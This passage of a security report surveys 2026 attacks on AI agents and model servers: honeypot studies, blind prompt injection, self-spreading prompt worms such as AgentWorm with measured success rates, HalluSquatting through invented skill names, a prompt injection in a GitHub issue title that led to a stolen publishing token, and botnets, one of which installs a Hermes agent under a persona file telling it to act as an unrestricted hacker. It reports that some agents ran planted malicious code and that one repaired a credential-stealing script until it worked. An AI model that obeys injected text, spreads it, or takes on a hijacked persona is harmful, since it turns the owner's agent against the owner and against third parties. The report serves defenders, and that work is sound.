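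In a longer experiment, Elzer and colleagues ran four decoy Ollama servers from 29 June to 20 September 2026, two in a commercial cloud and two at a university. They recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 addresses. Most visitors only found servers and listed their models, and the typical address sent two or three requests. One address sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the total. A minority of visitors tried to run commands, install cryptocurrency miners or have the model use tools. The number of interactions with decoys is therefore a poor measure of how many attackers there are, or of how many do harm.

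### Attack tools that borrow someone else's model

Some intruders steal model access to resell it. Others use it for their own attacks, which saves them money and avoids a provider that might recognise the attacks and close their account. Both groups take computing power from the owner of the model server, but those running attacks also use the server to help harm other people.

Researchers at Zenity Labs caught three operators doing this with decoy servers. Some decoys imitated Ollama, and others imitated LiteLLM, a proxy that companies use to send requests to many model providers. Zenity dates the activity between March and May 2026, but all three cases it describes took place on 19 and 20 March.

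One operator connected Strix, a program that lets a model search websites for weaknesses, and directed it at a French auction site. Repeated requests to retry suggest that a person was steering it. Zenity blocked the attempt. A second operator connected HexStrike AI, a set of 150 hacking tools, but gave the model no target. A third used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with detailed instructions to analyse websites and never refuse, but sent only test messages such as a greeting.

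Zenity could see all this because an attack tool, like any agent, has to send the model its full instructions and list of tools with every request, and it often sends its target too. A company that inspects requests to its model server could recognise an attack tool from this information. Most owners of open servers do not know that strangers are using them and would notice only that the machine was busy.

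Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts across the whole decoy network, so these three operators are striking examples, not typical visitors. They also attempted different things, and only the first aimed at a real target.

Sysdig observed a more elaborate tool on 12 June 2026. Someone found an open Ollama server that Sysdig could monitor and used it for about eight and a half hours, then returned two days later for another six and a half. The tool divided an attack into small tasks for the model: identify the software on a target, match it to known flaws, write a test exploit, look for passwords in the files obtained, and gain more rights on the machine. Ordinary code, rather than the model, checked whether each attempt had worked. Clark reports that the tool also instructed the model to treat text from the target as data, to protect it against prompt injection.

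The tool requested seven models by name, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the Ollama server could not have provided. Its developer had apparently built it to work with any model and switched to a free server to avoid paying. A tool that calls a model hundreds of times in one attack would soon use up Joan's $100 allowance, while an open server is free and limited only by its speed.

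Sysdig calls the developer a threat actor, but all the tool's targets while Sysdig was watching were on private networks, including practice websites the developer had made and addresses used by a hacking course. During the first session, the developer added stages to the tool and rewrote its instructions. Clark acknowledges that it could have been the project of a criminal, a student or a professional tester. Using the server without permission was theft in any case. The case shows that someone could develop an automated attack tool for hours on another person's hardware, but not that the tool ever broke into anything outside a practice range.

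Zenity compares this kind of abuse to a botnet, but the comparison is loose because the intruder does not control the server and cannot use it to send traffic to a victim. The server only answers questions, and the access ends when the owner closes the port or adds a password. An intruder with access to many open servers could get many model answers for free, but would need other machines to act on them.

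### Break-ins at companies that hold many keys

In August 2026, Wiz and Microsoft published accounts of attackers who broke into AI servers to steal keys and install cryptocurrency miners, rather than only using an open model.

Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* is based on decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and several programs for building agents. LiteLLM, a proxy, attracts attackers because a company may store the keys for all its model providers there. The attackers knew to look for LiteLLM's master key in memory, since it was not in any file on disk. They also asked the proxy which model was answering, which would let them decide whether to steal the key, use the model through the proxy or move on.

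Some of the attackers used a technique that Wiz calls blind prompt injection, which could also work on personal agents. An attacker sends text that tells an agent to run a command, but can't see the agent's reply. The command makes the computer look up a web address unique to that target. If the lookup reaches the attacker's server, the attacker knows which agent ran the command and can then send another that installs a miner. An attacker can repeat this across thousands of systems because the lookups show which attempts worked.

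Wiz saw the commands running on its decoys but did not capture what triggered them, so it reconstructed the prompts' wording. The decoys imitated agent-building programs that were open to strangers. But OpenClaw normally keeps strangers' chat messages from the model, so an attacker would have to place the prompt in a web page or email that the agent reads. Requiring approval for commands would stop the attack at the first lookup.

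Attacks on LiteLLM are better documented than attacks exploiting OpenClaw's flaws. Wiz notes that CISA added a LiteLLM flaw to its list of known exploited flaws in June, when the list included none of OpenClaw's. Other researchers have linked attacks using that flaw to the ransomware group Qilin.

Microsoft investigated three break-ins to systems that people were using, so its evidence is stronger than a decoy's in showing that attackers succeeded against real targets. In the first, the intruder entered through LiteLLM, copied the keys LiteLLM could access and used a stolen database password to collect more. The intruder then prepared the machine for cryptocurrency mining, removed other criminals' miners and added a login key to get back in later.

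The second victim used RAGFlow, a program that lets models search a company's documents. The attacker changed its code to send them a copy of any new model key an administrator entered. Replacing a stolen key is normally the right response, but here it would have given the attacker the new key too, unless the company had first removed the altered code. If an intruder has changed the files on Joan's server, she should likewise clean or rebuild it before entering new keys.

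In the third case, the attacker used Kestra, a program for automating tasks, to read secrets from other containers on the machine and install a miner to make money directly from the computer. Microsoft does not report what the attackers did with any of the model keys. They may also have sold the keys, but the investigation did not trace any to a marketplace.

Microsoft advises companies to give each team a separate key with its own spending limit. Joan could likewise give her agent its own key and limit. Anyone who stole that key could spend only up to the limit, and Joan could cancel the key without disrupting her other work.

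### Evidence about personal agents

Most of these observations concern model servers and company software, not programs like Joan's.

| Observer | System | Period (2026 unless stated) | What attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Fogel | Decoy model and MCP servers | December 2025 to January | 35,000 sessions by several groups |
| Fogel and Cohen | Decoy OpenClaw gateway | Late January | Requests for credentials and chat history |
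| Zenity Labs | Decoy Ollama and LiteLLM servers | 19 and 20 March | Three operators connected attack tools |
| Clark | Open Ollama server | 12 to 14 June | One developer ran an attack tool |
| Elzer and colleagues | Decoy Ollama servers | 29 June to 20 September | 290,887 interactions, mostly searches |
| Wiz | Decoy AI proxies and agent-building programs | 90 days, reported in August | Key theft, prompt injection and mining |
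| Microsoft | Real LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra installations | Reported in August | Three break-ins |

Only the decoy gateway from late January clearly imitated a personal agent. Elzer and colleagues mention another project, HIVE-AI, with five fake services, including one called ClawBot. The five services together received 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days, so these figures are a poor measure of interest in agents.

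The observations still matter to agent owners because the same people could make money from both kinds of target. A reseller can add Joan's key to a router as easily as a company's, and visitors to the decoy gateway requested the file that contains such keys. But none of these observers traced resold access to a key from a personal agent. A buyer would find it hard to trace such a link because the router hides the key. The model provider sees only a valid key, which may have come from Joan's server, a Moltbook message or a skill that exposed it.

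## Experiments in infecting many agents at once, 2024 to July 2026

Hijacking thousands of agents one at a time would be difficult. Researchers have tested two faster methods in the laboratory. In one, an infected agent passes the attacker's text on to other agents. In the other, many agents separately download the same malicious project or skill because their models get a name wrong.

### Text that copies itself

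A computer worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine. In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed that plain text could spread in a similar way among AI email assistants. They named their worm Morris II, after one that spread across the internet in 1988. Before writing an email, the assistants searched old messages for relevant information, a common method called retrieval-augmented generation.

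1. The attacker emails a victim, whose assistant automatically stores the message.
2. The victim later asks for help with another email. The assistant retrieves several stored messages, including the attacker's, and gives them to the model.
3. The attacker's text gets the model to collect private details from the other messages and to copy the whole text into its answer.
4. The assistant sends the answer to someone else, whose assistant stores it, and the cycle starts again.

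The attacker needs a text x for which the model's output, G(x), contains both x and the stolen data. The same text then works on the next assistant.

In the experiments with Morris II, about one in five of the model's emails compromised a new assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. It concludes that such a worm is feasible, but that nobody has observed one on public email systems. Cohen and colleagues built the assistant themselves because a test on a real service could have released the worm. Morris II needs assistants that store and reuse messages automatically. An owner who reads each draft before sending it might notice a strange block of text.

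Text that has to copy itself is easier to detect, because the model's output resembles its input. Cohen and colleagues built a filter, the Virtual Donkey, that looks for this resemblance. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of harmless messages, or about three a day for someone who receives 200 emails daily. According to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), Lee and Tiwari introduced the term "prompt infection" for malicious instructions that spread from one agent to another.

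### A worm among OpenClaw agents

Morris II could only influence what an email assistant wrote. An OpenClaw agent can also run commands and edit its own standing instructions, so a worm could do more with it. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on several unmodified OpenClaw agents that shared a simulated group chat on one machine.

An infected agent welcomes a newcomer to the group and advises it to add some setup steps to AGENTS.md, the file that holds its operating instructions. If the newcomer agrees, the steps add a task to carry out at the start of every session and a rule to give others the same advice, all without further action by the attacker.

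The researchers tried three ways of passing on the text: a link to a web page, a recommended skill, and a message containing the text itself. They combined each with three tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources, and fetching new orders from a web address. The last task would give a botnet operator a command channel. They ran each combination 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. They counted a trial as a success only if the new agent kept the text, carried out the task after a restart and passed the text on.

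| Model | Web link | Skill | Message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

The attacking agent had up to three conversations of eight turns each to persuade its target. DeepSeek's rate rose from 54 percent after one conversation to 78 percent after three. The researchers had put the skill packages in place beforehand, so the high rate for skills does not account for ClawHub's screening. They tested no models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

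Once the text was in AGENTS.md, no agent removed it, and it was still there after five restarts in all 90 tests. In a separate test of chains of up to five agents, the worm infected an average of 4.8 agents through skills, 4.1 through links and 3.0 through messages. Messages infected the fewest because each agent's model rewrote the text slightly, until an instruction from a coordinator had become a suggestion from a colleague. A link or skill delivers the same text every time, but it depends on a single page or package that defenders can take down.

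### How far such a worm could spread

Zhang and colleagues projected the spread among 40,000 agents, assuming that each infected agent contacts five others per round. If owners cleaned 5 percent of infected agents each round, the share infected would settle at 95 to 97 percent. If they cleaned half, it would settle at 37 to 58 percent, depending on the model.

These projections depend heavily on the assumed number of contacts. The researchers' model implies that the infection persists if k × s is greater than c / (1 − c), where k is the number of agents that each infected agent contacts per round, s is the success rate and c is the share of infected agents that owners clean per round. At their overall success rate of 63 percent, each infected agent needs just over one contact every 12 rounds if owners clean 5 percent per round, and about 1.6 contacts per round if they clean 50 percent.

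Joan's agent talks only to Joan, so its k is zero unless she adds it to a group or signs it up for a network like Moltbook. Nobody has measured how many OpenClaw agents regularly read messages from other people's agents, so the projection is weak evidence about the real population. Zhang and colleagues also expect a slower spread outside the laboratory, where agents have other messages to attend to and people in the group may notice the odd requests.

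The tests of defences are more useful to owners. Adding warnings to the agent's instruction files lowered the success rate from 65 to 37 percent at best, because the model treated the warning and the worm's text as equally authoritative. Restricting which commands the agent could run stopped the harmful tasks, but the agents still kept the worm's text and passed it on. Running tools in a sandbox reduced every measure to zero because changes to AGENTS.md disappeared with the container. This protection fails if the sandbox has a flaw like those in Claw Chain.

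Few owners seem to use that protection. Zhang and colleagues found 50 configuration files on GitHub that people had apparently used for real agents, and none turned on the sandbox. But people who publish their settings may be less careful than most. An adapted version of the attack also worked on Hermes, where it succeeded in 57 percent of trials, compared with 91 percent for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

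*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a different kind of worm, which can infect computers that don't run an agent. It uses a language model to find and exploit flaws in other computers, then installs a copy of itself. In an isolated network, individual attacks often failed, but the copies kept attacking until some attempts succeeded.

### Names that models invent

Text that spreads from agent to agent cannot reach an agent that talks only to its owner. Spira and colleagues, including all three Morris II researchers, found a method that can reach such agents, which they call adversarial hallucination squatting, or HalluSquatting. A hallucination is a plausible but false answer from a model, and squatting means registering a name to catch people who are looking for something else.

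Suppose Martin wants his agent to install a skill that has become popular this week.

1. The attacker has already asked several models to fetch the same skill and noted the wrong names that they produce most often.
2. The attacker registers one of these names, if it is free, and publishes a skill there with malicious instructions or code.
3. Martin asks his agent for the real skill.
4. The model gives the wrong name, and the agent downloads the attacker's skill.
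5. The agent follows the instructions or runs the code with Martin's permissions.

The attacker never contacts Martin and does not need to know that he exists, and Martin has not misspelled anything. His own agent makes the connection, so there is no suspicious email to filter and closing the control panel does not help.

An attacker can easily put malicious text on an obscure web page, but few agents will read it. Pages that many agents read are normally hard to break into. HalluSquatting lets an attacker reach many agents without breaking into such a page, by exploiting the popularity of a project or skill that the attacker does not control.

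### Wrong owners on GitHub

A project's full name on GitHub includes the account that owns it. People tend to remember only the project's name, so a model asked to download the project has to supply the owner. Spira and colleagues asked six models for the command to download each of 15 projects, 100 times per model. The models named the wrong owner in 92.4 percent of answers about the ten projects from 2025 and 0.9 percent of answers about the five from 2018 or earlier.

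This is probably because the recent projects were missing from the models' training data. Newer models' training data will include these ten projects, but the same problem will occur with projects that appear after those models are trained.

The 92.4 percent figure overstates the opportunity for an attacker, because many wrong answers named accounts that already belonged to somebody else and some contained only a placeholder such as "username". An attacker could have registered the name in 27 percent of answers about recent projects. But these names were often predictable. For 12 of the 60 combinations of model and recent project, the same wrong name appeared in at least 90 percent of the answers.

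Searching the web for the project first prevented most mistakes. In tests with the command-line version of Cursor, a coding assistant, the agent chose the right project in 93.4 percent of runs when it searched and in 0.9 percent when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of runs. The user's wording affected whether the agent searched. For one project, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never searched when the user told it to download the project, but always searched when the user asked for the address.

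### Two naming errors on ClawHub

Spira and colleagues found that personal agents made similar mistakes with skills. Each skill on ClawHub has a title for people to read and a unique identifier for installing it, and an agent has to work out the identifier from the title.

One error is to drop a word. The researchers asked OpenClaw to install skill-vetter, the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub, with 212,000 installs. They ran ten trials with each of four models, and none installed the requested skill in any trial. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 chose the same wrong identifier every time. Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in eight trials and picked a different wrong skill in the other two.

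The models had left out the word "skill". Whenever an owner asks for a skill, OpenClaw loads ClawHub's installation guide, which repeats that word so often that a model may treat it as filler. The researchers tested this explanation by replacing the word in the guide and asking six models the question directly. The models gave the wrong identifier in 17 of 60 answers, compared with 48 with the original guide. The guide's wording therefore explains much of the error, but not for Opus 4.6, which gave the wrong identifier in all ten answers with either version.

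The other error occurs when a skill's title and identifier are very different. A calendar skill may have the product's full name as its title and an abbreviation as its identifier. Even if the owner copies the title exactly from ClawHub, the agent has to guess the identifier from it and may produce one that does not exist. Skills with Chinese documentation were especially vulnerable. For three of them, ClawHub's search did not list the real skill among the first ten results for an English request.

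In 127 of 140 trials across 14 skills, OpenClaw with Sonnet 4.6 chose an identifier that an attacker could have registered. The researchers had picked these skills as examples of the two errors, so this is not the error rate for a typical skill. They did not estimate how many of ClawHub's more than 56,000 skills have names that lead to these errors. The errors also occurred in ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two smaller agents that can install skills from ClawHub.

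### From a wrong name to running code

Fetching the wrong skill does harm only if the agent then obeys it. In tests with OpenClaw, Spira and colleagues published harmless copies of real skills under the wrong names and measured how often agents fetched them. They then added malicious code to an unpublished copy on their own machine and measured how often the agent ran the code when the user later asked it to use the skill. The code opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an outsider a command line on the victim's computer.

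The coding assistants instead received a copied GitHub project. Its script looked like a setup check but collected passwords and keys. The researchers used fake ones for the test.

| Program | Model | Fetched the planted copy | Ran the code once fetched | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 20% |
| Cursor | Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 7 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 17 | 30% |
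| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 7 | 35% |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 11 | 45% |
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 Codex | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| OpenClaw | Opus 4.6 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 80% |
| OpenClaw | Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 100% |

For OpenClaw, the overall figure is the product of two separately measured rates. Opus 4.6 never refused to run the code, and it scored below 100 percent only because it fetched a different skill twice. GPT-5.4 Codex was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused. This suggests that what a model does before running the scripts matters as much as whether it gets the skill's name right.

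Some of the planted projects contained blunt malicious orders addressed to AI agents, and no coding assistant refused because of that text. In one run, an agent found an error in the malicious script, corrected it and reran the script until the theft succeeded.

### How close this comes to a botnet

SecurityWeek's *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (2026) compares the method with Mirai, a botnet that took over internet-connected devices. Since almost any computer can run an agent, a botnet built this way could include a much wider range of machines. However, the experiments measured only the chance of infecting one agent at a time, so they don't show how many machines such a botnet could infect.

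With so few trials, ten successes in ten are compatible with a true rate as low as about 70 percent, and four in ten with a rate from about 12 to 74 percent. Each OpenClaw trial also started with a fresh installation, no memory and the same short request. In ordinary use, Joan's agent might have notes about the skill she wants, or she might paste in its exact address.

The 212,000 installs of skill-vetter are a poor estimate of the number of potential victims. If agents nearly always got the name wrong, requests like those in the tests could hardly have made the real skill so popular. Either many users installed it another way, perhaps by copying the exact command, or the count is inflated. Spira and colleagues could have learned more from the harmless copies they put on ClawHub, but they do not report how many outsiders installed those copies.

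If 1,000 owners asked for a popular skill in the tested wording before anyone removed the attacker's copy, and all of them later used it, the attacker would gain between 400 and 1,000 machines at the rates in the table. A botnet of 50,000 machines would take 50 to 125 skill names that each drew 1,000 owners in this way. An infected agent does not pass the skill on to others, so a marketplace can stop new infections through a name by removing it, but this would not clean the computers already infected.

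It is uncertain how quickly a marketplace would act against a malicious copy. The published copies were harmless, so they did not test the malware checks on GitHub or ClawHub. Spira and colleagues argue that attackers can get around such checks, and ClawHub's record earlier in the year supports this. But a copy of ClawHub's second most popular skill would probably attract more attention than the obscure skills that stayed up for months.

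Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests, and the tools built around them change even faster. The January version of Cursor's command-line tool named the wrong owner in 65 to 75 percent of runs. With the same model, the April version did so in less than 6 percent of runs when asked directly to download the project, because it now usually searched first. It still named the wrong owner 90 percent of the time when the user asked it to print the command instead.

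A later experiment did reach other people's computers. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026), researchers scanned 6,214 websites of large companies and defence contractors for files that tell language models how to use a site. On 120 sites, these files mentioned software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful and published harmless packages that contacted their server when run. The first contact came within an hour. Coding agents, including Claude, Codex and Hermes, had been involved in the installations, according to the records.

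The experiment shows that agents on real networks will install a newly registered package without anyone contacting their owners, which Spira and colleagues had shown only on their own machines. It does not show how often models invent names in daily use, because the mistake here was in the companies' own files.

An invented package name can also end up in written instructions, and once people have copied it into their skills, even a model that never invents names will use it. In *agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands*, a researcher at the security company Aikido describes a package that did not exist, although many copied skills included a command to run it. He registered the name before an attacker could, and nobody was harmed. No major project had included the command.

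### Countermeasures and the vendors' replies

Spira and colleagues' main proposed countermeasure is to make agents search for a project or skill before they download it. They suggest building the search into the download tool, so that it does not depend on the model's choice. On GitHub this would prevent most of the errors, but one project shared its name with others, and agents often chose the wrong one even after searching.

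When the researchers registered English identifiers for the three skills with Chinese documentation, their copies came first in ClawHub's search results, with more than twice the score of the next skill. An agent that searched and took the top result would still have installed a copy. To prevent this, ClawHub would need to improve its ranking, or the agent would need to tell its owner who published the skill and ask for confirmation.

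Spira and colleagues also suggest that marketplaces themselves register the wrong names that models are likely to produce and redirect them to the real skill. This seems practical for the most popular skills, since the researchers could predict many of the errors from the titles and identifiers alone. Their proposal to ban different owners from using the same project name would be much harder to adopt on GitHub, where people routinely copy a project under its original name to work on it. Rewording ClawHub's guide would take almost no effort and should reduce the dropped-word error for most models.

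The researchers told the companies about their findings between February and May 2026, before publishing. Few accepted that the problem was theirs to fix. GitHub replied that letting people create projects under free names was expected behaviour. Cursor and OpenAI said their reward programmes for security flaws did not cover such reports. Anthropic classed the issue as a model error in other companies' products and referred the researchers to another address, from which they had received no reply by the time they wrote their paper. Google passed the report to a product team, and the makers of Cline said they would consider adding warnings.

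NanoClaw's developers pointed out that their agent runs in a container, so the reverse shell gave no access to the rest of the computer. They acknowledged that an intruder in the container could still read whatever the agent could.

OpenClaw closed the report because the attack depends on a trusted owner installing malicious content. This reasoning is weaker here than when an owner adopts a stranger's routine, because Martin never chose to trust the attacker. He asked for a well-known skill by its correct title, and his agent installed a different one.

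ClawHub, which belongs to the same project, gave a more useful answer. It agreed that invented names were a risk but argued that its screening would stop an attacker who had only registered such a name. It was considering reserving the names most open to abuse, checking new skills for names similar to existing ones, and having agents confirm a skill's details before installing it.

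## Botnets that hunt AI services or install their own agents, February to October 2026

Attackers were already using simpler methods on real computers while researchers tested worms and invented names in closed networks. One attacker installed OpenClaw on strangers' machines through a software update. Others built botnets that searched for AI services or ran an agent on every machine they captured.

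### OpenClaw inside a Cline update

Programmers install the command-line version of the coding assistant Cline from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Early on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing token to release version 2.3.0 there. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), the only change from the genuine program was an instruction that made npm also install the latest version of OpenClaw. Cline's developers released a clean version about eight hours later.

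*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), written for the security company StepSecurity, puts the number of downloads at about 4,000. This is plausible for an ordinary eight hours, because *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads for the 30 days up to the attack, or about 4,650 per eight hours. Fewer people were probably affected, because automated build systems often download a fresh copy each time they run. But the instruction did work on some machines, since Microsoft noticed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

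Likhith and Plate disagree about the danger. Likhith warned that OpenClaw runs a permanent background service, which would give an attacker lasting access, and pointed to CVE-2026-25253, the stolen-token flaw. Plate replied that the update neither set up nor started the gateway. Plate's account fits the attacker's one-line change better. The update also fetched the newest version of OpenClaw, which already included the fix for CVE-2026-25253. That version still had the password-guessing flaw that Oasis Security published nine days later, but a web page could exploit that flaw only if the gateway was running.

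On a machine where nobody had used OpenClaw before, the attacker had installed an agent with no running gateway, model key or chat account, and so had no obvious way to command it. Plate thought the attack looked more like a prank. Nobody has established who did it or why. With the same token, the attacker could have delivered an infostealer or an agent already set up to take their orders.

The thief probably got the token by manipulating another AI agent. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains the weakness:

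1. In December 2025, Cline's developers set up Claude to examine new problem reports on the project's GitHub page. Anyone could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the temporary computer that processed it.
2. An attacker could put a prompt injection in a report's title and so get Claude to run the attacker's code.
3. That computer had few rights, but it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that built Cline's nightly release. The attacker's code could fill the cache until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then put altered ones in their place.
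4. The nightly job would load the altered files, which gave the attacker access to the publishing tokens.

The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this on 1 January and got no response. When he published it on 9 February, Cline's developers removed the faulty automation within half an hour and began replacing their tokens. But they deleted the wrong npm token, and the page they used to check their work showed no active tokens. They therefore didn't notice that the exposed token still worked, and someone used it eight days later.

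The thief may have known about the weakness before Khan published it. A timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* shows that someone filed a report containing a prompt injection on 28 January, then closed it and changed its title to "user error". The same account opened and closed more test reports over the next three days. This suggests that an attacker had found the weakness almost two weeks before it became public, but the timeline does not prove that this person stole the token.

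StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the altered package 14 minutes after its release. Cline normally published through an automated system that attached a signed record of each version's origin, but this version had none. Cline's developers had left the older kind of token active alongside the new system, so the stolen token still worked. A programmer who waited two days before installing any new version would have avoided the package.

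### How NadMesh finds its targets

NadMesh is a conventional botnet that, unusually, targets AI services. XLab, a research team at the Chinese security company QiAnXin, noticed it in early July 2026. QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* (2026) describes a central server that sends each infected machine blocks of internet addresses. The machine scans them for weak services, breaks in where it can and reports back. Ordinary scripts choose the targets, and none of the components that XLab describes uses a language model.

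One script uses Shodan to look for AI services, including the model server Ollama, the image generator ComfyUI and several programs for building agents. These go near the front of the queue.

| Priority | What NadMesh scans |
|---|---|
| 50 | Machines on which it found a weakness in the past seven days |
| 20 | AI services found through Shodan, and weaknesses from the past 24 hours |
| 10 | Parts of the internet that have produced many weak machines |
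| 5 | Random address blocks that belong to cloud providers |
| 0 | Random blocks that an infected machine picks when it has no task |

In the third row, the search concentrates on places where it has already succeeded. Every five minutes, a script takes the 50 most productive blocks of 65,536 addresses and queues 2,000 smaller blocks of 256 addresses from within them. If the infected machines kept up, they would scan about 16 percent of the 50 large blocks per round. Joan's rented server would therefore be more likely to be scanned if many other customers of her hosting company had left their servers open.

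XLab lists MCP servers as the highest-priority way in. Some of these servers offer a tool that runs commands, so that a model can use the computer. If the server accepts connections from the internet and requires no credentials, NadMesh can call that tool directly. No model is involved, so the attack needs no prompt injection and a model's safety training does not prevent it. An owner can prevent the attack by keeping the server off the public internet or by requiring a login.

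This order reflects the operator's preference and doesn't measure how often each method works. Of the methods XLab lists, only the one for MCP servers is specific to AI. The rest use Docker, databases without passwords, weak login passwords and other familiar weaknesses in server software. XLab says NadMesh is aimed squarely at AI infrastructure, which is true of how it picks targets but less true of how it breaks into them.

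NadMesh also appears not to target personal agents. The roughly 30 ports it scans do not include OpenClaw's default port, and it does not search for OpenClaw on Shodan. It could still take over Joan's server through an unprotected database or a weak password, and the intruder could then reach her agent's files.

### What NadMesh takes and how large it was

Once on a machine, NadMesh collects credentials for Amazon's cloud, including its model service Bedrock, and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many computers. It copies settings files in which programmers often keep API keys. It also records which models the machine can use and which of its MCP tools an attacker could exploit. XLab concludes that the operator values this information more than the machine. A cloud key can be worth far more than one server because a thief can use it to rent hundreds more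 at the owner's expense.

NadMesh is hard to remove. It adds the operator's login key to the server, hides copies of itself in several folders and schedules tasks that restart it. If the owner removes one of these, the others bring it back. Each copy is slightly different, so antivirus software can't recognise it by matching it to a known file.

The operator runs NadMesh much like a commercial product, releasing updates to a few machines first and using a web panel to track the share of attacks that succeed. The panel's totals come from the operator and are a poor guide to the number of infected machines, because they count such things as access keys and exploitable tools, and one company server may hold dozens of keys. Decoys also inflate the totals. NadMesh blacklists an address as a probable honeypot only after ten deployments there that it has not recorded as failures, so a single decoy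 could count ten times. In July, XLab described the botnet as still at an early stage, based on its own observations, which are more reliable than the panel's totals.

### Carbonato and its hired hand

The operators of Carbonato, another botnet, put an AI agent on each machine they capture, whereas NadMesh uses fixed programs. According to ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026), the botnet was discovered because its operators had left their own store of software open to the internet since May. Researchers at ThreatDown, a security company, copied 4.3 gigabytes from it in one day in August. The files went back to October 2024 and also included fake cryptocurrency wallets.

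Carbonato gets in through Docker's daemon, the background service that starts and stops containers. If an administrator lets the daemon accept commands over the network without requiring credentials, anyone who can connect can start a container with full access to the host computer. This is a different mistake from the exposed control panels of January, since running OpenClaw in Docker doesn't require opening the daemon to the network.

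The takeover then runs by itself:

1. Carbonato starts a container that can read and change all the computer's files, and uses it to run commands on the computer itself.
2. The computer opens an outgoing connection to a relay in Costa Rica, through which the operators can log in. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not stop this.
3. A script adds the operators' login key, disguises the container as a standard part of Linux and sets up scheduled tasks that restore anything the owner deletes.
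4. Carbonato installs Hermes, the personal agent from Nous Research, and overwrites its persona file, SOUL.md.
5. Every five minutes, the computer searches neighbouring networks for more open Docker daemons and attacks them in the same way.

Carbonato does not exploit a flaw in Docker or Hermes, so updating either one would not keep it out. Antipov (2026) stresses in *Carbonato захватывает Docker-серверы через Telegram. Для взлома даже не нужны уязвимости* that AI plays no part in the break-in or the spread. The agent starts work only after ordinary scripts have taken over the machine.

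### How the operators direct the agents

The operators left the Hermes program unchanged and replaced only its persona file, which contains instructions for how the agent should behave. The new 39-line file names the agent GH0ST, describes it as a senior hacker without moral restrictions, and instructs it to keep its access and do whatever the operators ask. It ranks API keys for AI services as the most valuable thing to steal, ahead of server logins and databases.

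An operator types a task into Telegram, and Hermes sends it to a language model along with the persona file. The agent then follows the same loop as Joan's agent does when she asks about an invoice, but it runs its commands on the captured machine and reports to a criminal. The operators don't have to write a program for each task or learn how each victim's system is set up.

In July, security companies had described two other attacks that used Hermes, according to The Hacker News' *Carbonato Botnet Compromises Docker Hosts to Deploy Telegram-Controlled Hermes AI Agent* (2026). In one, an attacker in China sent Hermes instructions through Telegram and had a DeepSeek model choose targets and launch attacks. In the other, attackers ran Hermes unattended against Thailand's Ministry of Finance and got into several systems. Hermes suits criminals for the same reasons it suits ordinary users: it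 is free, already works with Telegram, and will run commands without asking for approval.

Using a well-known agent also makes the intrusion harder to recognise. Many people use Hermes legitimately, so antivirus software has no good reason to flag it. For the same reason, ThreatDown advises companies not to block Hermes but to look for the disguised container, the unexpected login key and the connection to the relay. Finding Hermes on a server where the company had not installed it would also be a clue.

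The agents all send their requests to a model gateway that the operators run. Shutting it down would leave the agents unable to work out what to do, but the operators would still have their tunnel and login keys, and could continue by hand or supply another model. On 3 September the gateway was still running, along with six of the seven software stores that ThreatDown had found.

If Joan had left a Docker daemon open on her server, Carbonato would have installed a second agent next to hers. Her own agent could have kept answering her messages as before, but the second agent would have had full rights on the machine. It could have read the file with her model key, which GH0ST is instructed in its persona file to look for first. She would have had to rebuild the server and then cancel every key on it.

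Carbonato's operators worked on it steadily, as the 234 labelled versions of the software in their store show, but it is unclear how many machines they infected. Each captured machine searches the networks around it, so the botnet could grow quickly inside a company where many servers had open daemons, but would find few new victims on a network where no other server had one.

The operators may be in Costa Rica. The relay is there, some settings use the local time zone, and one Telegram name includes the country's dialling code. ThreatDown considers none of these clues enough for a firm attribution, and someone elsewhere could have rented the relay and picked the name.

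### The agent that Symantec captured

Carbonato's operators ran their own model gateway. Another group tried to get a model for free by connecting an attack agent to any unprotected model server it could find, including a decoy belonging to the security company Symantec.

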